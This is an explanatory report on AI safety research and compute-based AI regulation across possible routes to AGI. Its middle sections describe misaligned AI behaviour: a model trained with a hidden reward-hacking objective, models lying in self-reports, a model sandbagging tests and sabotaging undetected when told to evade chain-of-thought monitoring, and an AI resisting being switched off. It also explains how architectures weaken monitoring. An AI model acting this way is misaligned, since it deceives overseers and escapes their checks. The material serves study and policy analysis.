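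Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the similarity could arise by chance. They shuffled the items, which might pair one network's response to the beagle with the other's response to a teapot. Any similarity that remained had to be accidental, and larger networks produced more of it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this accidental similarity removed most of the upward trend in measures that compare all the items at once. The trend in shared neighbours survived, but the distances between those neighbours differed from one network to another.

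*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical. It concludes that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and calls for tests based on what networks do with their representations. By contrast, *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) starts from the view that architecture and training seem to make little difference to the final representation. But its experiments show that researchers can raise or lower agreement by choosing different pictures.

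The most worrying result for safety comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable numbers. The models resembled each other in how they processed a question but much less in how they reasoned towards an answer. Untrained models, whose numbers were still random, scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the shared transformer design, which a different kind of AI wouldn't have. The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because they use one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to give inflated scores.

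A shared sense of which things are alike could still help researchers guess what a new system's patterns mean, but it would help less with working out the system's goals. Two systems could both have a clear concept of being switched off, and one might accept it while the other tried to prevent it.

### Experiments with deliberately misaligned models

Some researchers train a model to misbehave to study how misbehaviour arises and whether anyone can detect it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave an LLM a hidden objective, which was to do whatever would earn high scores from the flawed programs that graded its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

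Researchers could repeat this contest with almost any AI they knew how to train, but they might need another way to plant the objective. Anthropic's researchers planted it partly by training the model on invented documents about flaws in the scoring programs, a method that wouldn't work on a system that doesn't learn from text.

Experiments on LLMs might give different results on another kind of AI. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, learning to cheat on programming problems made an LLM behave worse elsewhere unless it had permission to cheat, probably because human text links cheating with bad character. An AI trained only by reward might cheat just as often on the same problems without misbehaving elsewhere, and telling it that cheating was allowed might have no effect. Repeating the experiment on such an AI would still be worthwhile, since it would show whether a remedy that works for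 LLMs works for another kind of AI.

A planted fault can also differ from one that develops naturally. Researchers may learn to find the kinds of faults they know how to plant, and a new design could develop other kinds.

### Training for honesty

Developers can ask a model to report, after each task, whether it broke any rules, and reward it for accurate reports. Whether this encourages honesty can depend on whether the model loses its reward for the task when it admits breaking a rule. Suppose a model has cheated, and it can earn one point for the task and another for its report. If it loses the task point by admitting the cheating, an honest report leaves it with one point. A lie earns two points if undetected and none if detected, so lying earns more on average whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. If the model keeps its task point whatever it admits, an honest report leaves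 it with two points and a lie earns less on average, even if the chance of detection is only 1%.

This calculation applies to any system that learns from reward, so the method could transfer to many designs, but it is less certain what each system would learn from it. An LLM has already learned from human text what a confession is, and its honesty in the reports that developers check may generalise to those they don't. A system without this background might learn to be truthful only where it predicts a check. The method also needs a system that can describe its own conduct in words.

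### Reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the route to AGI more than any other major safety method does. A monitor, usually another AI, reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that this monitoring can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions.

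*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why monitoring a model's chain of thought works on transformers. Information in a transformer passes from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A model with *L* layers can therefore do only about *L* consecutive steps of reasoning before it has to write something down. A 100-layer model must write down at least some of its reasoning to work out a plan that takes 1,000 consecutive steps. People can usually understand what the model writes because it learned to write from human text.

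Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that require a model to reason in text and tasks on which it merely tends to. Monitoring that text gives better protection on the first kind, because the model can't stop writing out its reasoning without failing the task. Even then, it could write down harmless reasoning and leave out the rest. Some harmful actions may also need too little reasoning to leave a trace in the text.

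A change of architecture can remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. In a looped transformer, information passes through the same group of layers several times before the model produces a token. If 20 of a model's 100 layers run ten times each, it can do 80 + 200 = 280 steps in a row without writing any of them down. LeCun's planning agents would need no text at all, because they would compare predicted states of the world.

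OpenAI has already taken a small step in this direction. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses looping in part of its network. Studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy the idea. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

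Tests on OpenAI's models suggest that monitoring a model's chain of thought is getting harder. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at changing how they reasoned when told to, which made it difficult for them to hide anything. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text, and found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

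In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported several factors that affect how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also make this possible. Reward-based training and training on other models' output can give a model more control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

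Chain-of-thought monitoring may stop working even if LLMs do become AGI, but it is still valuable for now. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, and they would have learned much less from action logs alone about why the agents did it. One technique from this research could also be useful for AI that doesn't reason in text. Researchers sometimes change a sentence in a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They could do something similar with a planning agent by changing one of its predictions and checking whether it chooses a different plan.

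### Using LLMs to make other AI safe

Research that applies only to LLMs could still help indirectly if LLMs do much of the work of designing the next kind of AI. A misaligned LLM might sabotage the safety work on its successor, while an aligned one could test the new system, monitor its behavior and look for flaws in its training.

An LLM used to research the safety of a different kind of AI needs to do good work as well as avoid serious harm. Shah and colleagues point out that an aligned model would try its best to align the next one, whereas a misaligned model under strict control might do poor research that people can't easily check. Even an honest LLM could make mistakes, because nobody has a quick way to test whether a proposed safety method works on a superintelligence, so it would need to say when it was unsure.

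The same assistants would also speed up work on making the new AI more capable. If they sped up that work more than they sped up safety research, LLM alignment research could leave less time to prepare for the new AI.

### How to divide the effort

A simple calculation shows how much the route should affect a research budget. Let *p* be the chance that LLMs become AGI, and suppose a piece of LLM research is worth 1 in that case. If some other design gets there first, the research keeps a share *k* of its value. Its expected value is:

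*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*

The table compares three kinds of LLM research with route-neutral work, such as better computer security or defences against engineered viruses. The values of *k* are invented, and so is the assumption that route-neutral work, because it isn't tailored to a particular design, is worth 0.7 in either case.

| Research | *k* | Expected value if *p* is 80% | Expected value if *p* is 20% |
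|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Interpretability | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Route-neutral work | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Someone who thinks LLMs will probably become AGI should prefer all three kinds of LLM research to the route-neutral work. Someone who doubts it should prefer only the tests. When *p* is 20%, LLM research has to keep at least 62.5% of its value for a different kind of AI to match the route-neutral work. The two people disagree most about chain-of-thought monitoring and hardly at all about the tests.

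The 0.80 figure for chain-of-thought monitoring is probably too high, since the method is getting weaker on LLMs as well. The calculation also leaves out how many people already work on each problem. If hundreds of researchers study LLMs and five study brain-like AGI, a sixth researcher on brain-like AGI might achieve more than another one on LLMs, even if LLMs are the more likely route.

Byrnes distinguishes two reasons for planning around LLMs. One is that they will probably become AGI. The other is that the case where they do is more urgent and easier to work on, so it deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Shah and colleagues give both kinds of reason. They consider the current paradigm the most plausible route to AGI, and they say they couldn't develop a useful plan without some model of how AGI will be built.

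Urgency can make interpretability the better choice even for a researcher who thinks LLMs will probably not become AGI. Suppose *p* is 20%, but research done now matters three times as much if LLMs do become AGI, because AGI would then arrive sooner. Interpretability is then worth (3 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 1.00, slightly more than route-neutral work, which is worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.98.

Byrnes considers both reasons coherent, but thinks many people who start with the second drift into the first, and then predict from LLMs which company will build AGI and how much computing power it will need. The argument from urgency also depends on there being time to study a different kind of AI once people know what it is. If researchers had only two years' warning, as Byrnes fears, they would have to do much of that work before they knew which design they were preparing for.

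## Laws triggered by training compute and type of model

Legislators, like safety researchers, have to prepare for AGI without knowing how it will work. The European Union, California and New York identify the most powerful models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Their rules also describe the type of model they cover in terms that fit LLMs well. An AGI built by another route might need far less compute or fit the description badly.

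### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own training data, but doesn't require it. Any AGI on the market should therefore fit, whatever its design. The definition excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

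Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers have to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

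The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also propose a quick test for whether a model is general-purpose. Its training must take more than 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft had used 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models it had looked at came from academics and research nonprofits, which it didn't consider typical of what the Act should cover.

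The second part of the test comes closest to assuming a route. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and believes no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. But the test isn't binding, and it has exceptions. A speech transcriber that took 10^24 FLOP to train would pass but not count, because it does only one thing. A model that fails the test still counts, "exceptionally", if it is general and competent at many tasks.

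### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". According to the law firm ZwillGen, these are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a foundation model learns from broad data, can produce many kinds of output by design, and can be adapted to many different jobs. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using the models internally, so some duties begin before a model goes on sale.

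New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The 2025 bill added a dollar threshold, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes, but amendments in 2026 brought the act's wording close to that of California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Training compute | Type of model | Who can change the figure |
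|---|---|---|---|
| EU test for a general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI model | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Foundation model | The state legislature |
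| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Foundation model | The state legislature |

### Why legislators count computation

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a standard LLM, the Commission's guidelines suggest this formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the presumption. For other designs, the developer can work from the hardware:

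*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they run, *H* is the peak speed of each chip and *U* is the share of that speed they achieve. If 5,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second run for 60 days at 40% of that speed, the total is just over 10^25 operations. The second formula doesn't depend on the architecture, so a developer could apply it to a planning agent or a brain simulation as easily as to an LLM.

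Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. The EU therefore expects them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations, even if they haven't finished training it. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by 30%. A test of the model's abilities can't give such early notice because there is nothing to test yet. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release.

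Training compute is also expensive, so rules based on it don't cover small firms. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, the run in the example costs about $14 million, and one that reached California's threshold would cost about $140 million. An official California Legislature analysis quotes the argument for SB 53 that it covers only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk in 2024. Regulators can supervise a handful of companies with huge data centres much more easily than every programmer with a computer.

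These advantages depend on dangerous models needing a lot of compute. The leading LLMs have needed it, but other designs may not.

### A brain-like AGI trained on a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a human-level, human-speed AGI would need something like one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU), both to run and to train from scratch. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and he bases his guess largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes. But we can calculate what the guess would mean for these laws if it is right.

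A good gaming GPU can do roughly 10^14 operations a second. Byrnes doesn't say how long training would take, so suppose it takes two weeks, which is about 1.2 million seconds. The total is then:

10^14 × 1.2 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 80,000 times below the EU's presumption. The same card would have to run for more than 3,000 years to reach it.

| Hardware and time | Total FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10^23 test | Compared with the EU's 10^25 presumption | Compared with the American 10^26 |
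|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, two weeks | 1.2 × 10^20 | 800 times below | 80,000 times below | 800,000 times below |
| 100 GPUs, two weeks | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8 times below | 800 times below | 8,000 times below |
| 100 GPUs, one year | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 times above | 30 times below | 300 times below |

So Byrnes's estimate could be 100 times too low and the system would still be below every threshold, but the error could also be much larger. Carlsmith's range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If an AGI had to do as much computation in training as a brain does in its first 30 years, it would need between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The upper end is ten times the threshold for the EU's presumption and equal to the American threshold. The example of the human brain therefore doesn't show that AGI would fall outside these laws, unless we also assume a low estimate of what the brain computes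 or a system that learns with much less practice than a person gets.

If Byrnes is right, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to this system, however capable it was. A threshold based on training cost wouldn't cover it either. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The electricity to run a gaming computer for two weeks costs well under $100.

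The EU's position is better in principle. The system would be general and competent at many tasks, so it could count as a general-purpose model under the exception in the guidelines. It would also have high-impact capabilities, and the stricter duties apply as soon as a model has them, whether or not it crosses 10^25. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute, so a developer below the threshold doesn't have to report anything. The Commission would need to find out about the system some other way. The Act allows a scientific panel to alert the Commission, which could then designate the model.

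Both steps depend on somebody outside the company knowing about the system. Byrnes expects its developers to release little or nothing during the two years before superintelligence, and the Act's definition excludes models in research before release. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that secretly used its AGI to decide on loans for European customers would probably be covered, but one that used it only to design a better AGI might not be.

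Lowering the threshold enough to cover this system would also cover a great deal of harmless work. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. At 10^20, the rule would apply to students' projects and to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely stay on topic for a page. No compute threshold could distinguish the tens of thousands of groups that Byrnes has in mind from everyone else with a few good graphics cards.

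### A planner that produces no language

Suppose LeCun's planning agents succeed, and one can operate factories, vehicles and computer networks but outputs only actions. Its training takes 10^26 FLOP, so the laws' compute thresholds wouldn't exclude it.

Under the EU's quick test, the planner wouldn't count as general-purpose, because it can't generate language, images or video. The Commission's guidelines discuss a similar case, a model for chess or video games trained with 10^24 FLOP. They put it outside the rules because it doesn't generate the right kind of output and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The planner doesn't generate the right kind of output either, but its set of tasks isn't narrow. Since the Act itself requires generality and doesn't mention language, the Commission could make an exception and class the planner as general-purpose. The presumption of systemic risk, which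 applies only to general-purpose models, would then cover it too. If the developer disagreed, the Court of Justice of the European Union would have the final word.

California's wording is more ambiguous. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 defines an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which clearly includes actions. But to count as a foundation model, a system must also be trained on a broad data set. A planner trained on millions of videos would meet this condition. Ineffable's planned system is a less clear case because it would generate its own training data. A court could reasonably call that a broad data set, but the legislators were probably thinking of text from the internet.

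Some details of the EU's guidelines cause similar difficulties. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its "large pre-training run", but Ineffable plans to have no pretraining. The guidelines also let developers leave out of their count the compute they spend on auxiliary models such as value functions, which estimate future reward. Developers can discard a value function after training an LLM, but in LeCun's design a learned estimate of future cost is a permanent part of the agent and helps it choose every plan. A regulator could insist on counting the compute used to train that part, because the guidelines' general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Doing so would be easier if the Commission clarified the point before anyone built such a system.

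I think this gap would mostly close as the planner approached AGI. A system that can do nearly all intellectual work has to be able to write reports, explain its decisions and answer questions, all of which require language. The gap matters more for a planner that falls short of AGI but could still do serious damage, for example by running a power grid badly. Regulators could deal with many of these systems through the rules for the products and services that contain them, because those rules don't depend on how the model works.

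### Ability that users buy after training

An LLM often does better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. This uses more inference compute, the computation a model performs when people use it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that rules based on training compute will work less well if developers come to rely on inference compute to make AI more capable.

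Take the model from the earlier example, whose training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose it has a 1% chance of finding a working attack on a certain computer system each time it tries. The chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If each attempt has 10,000 tokens, all 500 attempts take about 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the training compute. Repeated attempts therefore make success almost certain for a model that would almost certainly fail on a single attempt, while its training compute stays just below the threshold for the presumption. This works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, which is usually obvious in an attack on a computer.

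R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, is a real example. It came close to OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and programming tests, partly because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's presumption threshold. Training it to reason probably added too little compute to reach the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed DeepSeek's impact in its account of the EU threshold.

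The EU counts compute used to improve a model before deployment, including some inference. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with an existing model and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the original training of a larger model used to train a smaller one, or the generation of synthetic data that is already public. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a model for internal research and release only a much smaller model trained from it, which might stay below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 would still cover the larger model, because the law includes internal use.

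In *Compute accounting technical details*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a stricter count that includes the training of both models. He would also limit inference directly. In one version of his plan, governments would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running any AI system at more than 10^20 operations a second. A regulator could lower both limits as algorithms improved. The limit on running is roughly the capacity of a million gaming GPUs, so it would catch a company running a huge number of AGIs but not a criminal making 500 attempts at one attack.

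None of the thresholds in the three laws counts what customers do with a finished model. The EU could still designate a model that becomes dangerous with more inference, because the criteria in Recital 111 include autonomy, scalability and the tools the model can use. Testers could also let a model use a large amount of inference before deciding how capable it is. If an AGI needed a vast amount of inference for every task, it would have to run in large data centres, which governments can find. Ord points out that the first human-level systems would then have less impact, because few people could afford to run many copies.

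### General ability from many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "patchwork AGI" for a group of agents that has general intelligence only as a whole. They argue that safety research has concentrated on single systems and should take this route to AGI much more seriously.

Suppose 50 companies each train a specialised model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the models learn to cooperate. Their combined 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds every threshold, but the laws count compute for each model, so all 50 would be below both the EU's presumption and the American figure. If each model does only a narrow range of tasks, none is general-purpose. The Act also has a category for general-purpose AI *systems*, but a group that was general only as a whole would not qualify, because the Act defines these systems as based on a general-purpose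 model.

It is also unclear who would be responsible under the Act, which gives duties to a provider, the company or person that develops a model and places it on the market. No one developed this group as a product, and each of the 50 companies could truthfully report that its own model was harmless when tested alone. A regulator would have a better case if one company had designed the whole group. California defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough that a court might treat the group as one model and add up its compute.

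Existing groups of agents are usually less varied than this. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the agents were copies of two OpenAI models. Rules that cover a model can also cover its copies, and a regulator can ask the developer to test how the copies behave together. The law is weakest when agents from many unrelated developers interact.

The Commission could designate a model that many of the agents relied on, even if it was below the threshold. The criteria in Recital 111 include the number of businesses and people using a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of criterion for the Commission's research centre. Reach is relevant because a widely used model could spread the same fault to thousands of agents. But designating one model wouldn't oblige anyone to test the agents as a group.

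Tomašev and colleagues instead propose regulating how agents interact, through controlled markets with human oversight, reputations for agents and records that outsiders can audit. A government could require whoever runs such a market to keep logs and to halt trading in an emergency, as stock exchanges already do. This approach would work regardless of how an agent was built or how much compute had gone into it, but agents that communicated outside the market would escape it.

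### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they were only meant to be a first step. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best measure now available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A tax authority similarly chooses which accounts to audit by the size of certain deductions. This method flags some honest people and misses some cheats, but the authority can't examine everyone.

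The EU's legislators described 10^25 as an initial threshold. In Recital 111, they call for the Commission to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve and to add direct measures of capability. The guidelines describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" and say the Commission may use other measures later. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

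Some governments can act on such a warning faster than others. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, although Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power to adjust who was covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes in an annual report, and the legislature would have to pass them. If a design went from obscurity to superintelligence in two years, even the European procedure could be too slow, and the Californian one probably would be.

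The threshold also needs revising if LLMs remain the main route to AGI. Shah and colleagues reported that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has continued since the Act entered into force in August 2024, by December 2026 developers could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 using only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold may still be legally appropriate, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which have also improved. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears, so a threshold that keeps pace with the most advanced models can meet the legal definition and still miss dangerous ones.

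The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to work well. Her criticism applies more strongly to the American laws, which exempt models below 10^26 from the frontier rules, than to the EU's, which lets the Commission designate models below its threshold. For the large LLMs of 2026, compute is still an easy way to find most of the models that need attention. It would be much less useful for finding a small brain-like AGI, which the Commission couldn't designate until somebody told it that the model existed.

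## Rules based on capability, on the developer or on research itself

A technology-neutral rule applies to a product because of what it does or who makes it, regardless of how it works. For example, a speed limit covers both petrol and electric cars, but a limit on sulphur in fuel has no effect on electric cars. Compute thresholds resemble the sulphur limit, because a design that needs little enough compute would never reach them.

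Technology-neutral rules can still depend on hidden assumptions. A speed limit is written for vehicles that travel on roads, so it does nothing about a reckless drone pilot. Rules for AI can depend on developers noticing a danger in time, being rich, or needing a lot of chips.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires a developer to add safeguards once tests show that its system can do something dangerous. OpenAI has several in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

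- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can invent a new way to attack well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack, given only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions language, neural networks or training compute, so one of LeCun's planning agents could meet both.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. OpenAI first warned of this possibility on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical abilities, and it kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI made a new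 test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

The classification required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a misaligned model could attack other computers while still inside the company. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra and trained it to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

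The threshold is technology-neutral, but some of these safeguards depend on how the system works. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, which wouldn't work on a planning agent. The developer of a planning agent could learn from the tests that it was dangerous and still not know how to control it.

Capability thresholds depend on tests revealing a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. OpenAI had 25 days between its first public warning about Astra and the classification. In Byrnes's fastest scenario, which lasts less than a week, a developer would have to test the system during training and be ready to stop within hours or days.

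Tests can also miss an ability that rarely works. Suppose a system succeeds at an attack once in 500 attempts. Testers who try it 200 times have a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.998^200), but a criminal who tries 5,000 times is almost certain to succeed. A system may also hide its abilities, as Astra could when testers told it to, and testers can't write tests for dangers that nobody has thought of.

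Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that putting such thresholds into law could discourage testing. If legal duties began only when a developer discovered a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A government could make testing compulsory, but it can't supervise everyone who owns a graphics card, so it would have to decide who must test. The usual choice is companies with large training runs or budgets, which again assumes that AGI will be expensive.

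Officials can also block releases case by case. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on criteria it hasn't specified. A power like this could cover any design. But officials can use it only on systems they know about, so they might miss a brain-like AGI that its developers kept to themselves.

### Duties on large developers

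Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. They suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks similarly, with requirements that vary by size. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because medicines take years to develop and then stay the same. Financial products change too quickly for that, and AI models change even faster.

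A covered company that switched from LLMs to world models would keep the same duties. It might have to report regularly on major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. The rule could also cover a company that runs hundreds of small models together, or one that guards a new algorithm badly. Theft of an algorithm matters more if the design is cheap, because a thief who couldn't afford the data centres needed for a giant LLM, such as OpenAI's, could still use the algorithm for a brain-like AGI immediately.

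This approach assumes that AGI will come from a rich company. The main companies trying other routes are already borderline cases under the rule. To reach the $1 billion threshold, AMI Labs and Ineffable would each have to spend in a single year almost everything they raised in 2026. Safe Superintelligence, with a reported $8 billion, could plausibly cross it.

Illinois's SB 315 uses revenue instead, with a threshold of $500 million a year. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers above the same figure. Revenue is easy to check, but a company has to spend money on research before it has anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence would probably fall outside a revenue rule however dangerous its research became. A spending rule would be more likely to cover such a company before it had a product.

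The wording of a spending rule can also assume a particular AI design. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers work on advanced AI models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", that developers train on large and varied datasets. A company that scanned brains to build emulations could argue that it wasn't training anything. Ineffable could argue that its system has no dataset. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text only as an illustration, and a legislature could avoid both arguments by defining the research by its aim of general intelligence.

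A company might also try to split itself up to stay below the limit, but this probably wouldn't work for long, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Those methods wouldn't apply to 50 unrelated companies whose agents have general capabilities only as a group, because no single party controls them all.

Better wording wouldn't make the rules cover the tens of thousands of small groups that Byrnes has in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities become cheap, and say they have no "very good answer" for that case. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt such rules would work without close international cooperation. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own, because those companies would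 have the most powerful systems. That could also be true of brain-like AGI, since a rich company could run far more copies than a small group.

### Agreements to halt AI development

Some researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares leads. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress for as long as necessary, potentially decades, while people kept using existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They say that no government is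 ready to sign the treaty yet.

The draft limits both computing and research. Its rules on computing are much stricter than those in the EU or California:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| A cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

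Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years for 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 such chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

These limits would not stop the brain-like AGI that Byrnes imagines. Training it for two weeks on one gaming card would use about 1/80 of the compute that requires approval. Even 100 such cards would have roughly the computing power of ten H100s, so their owner wouldn't have to declare them.

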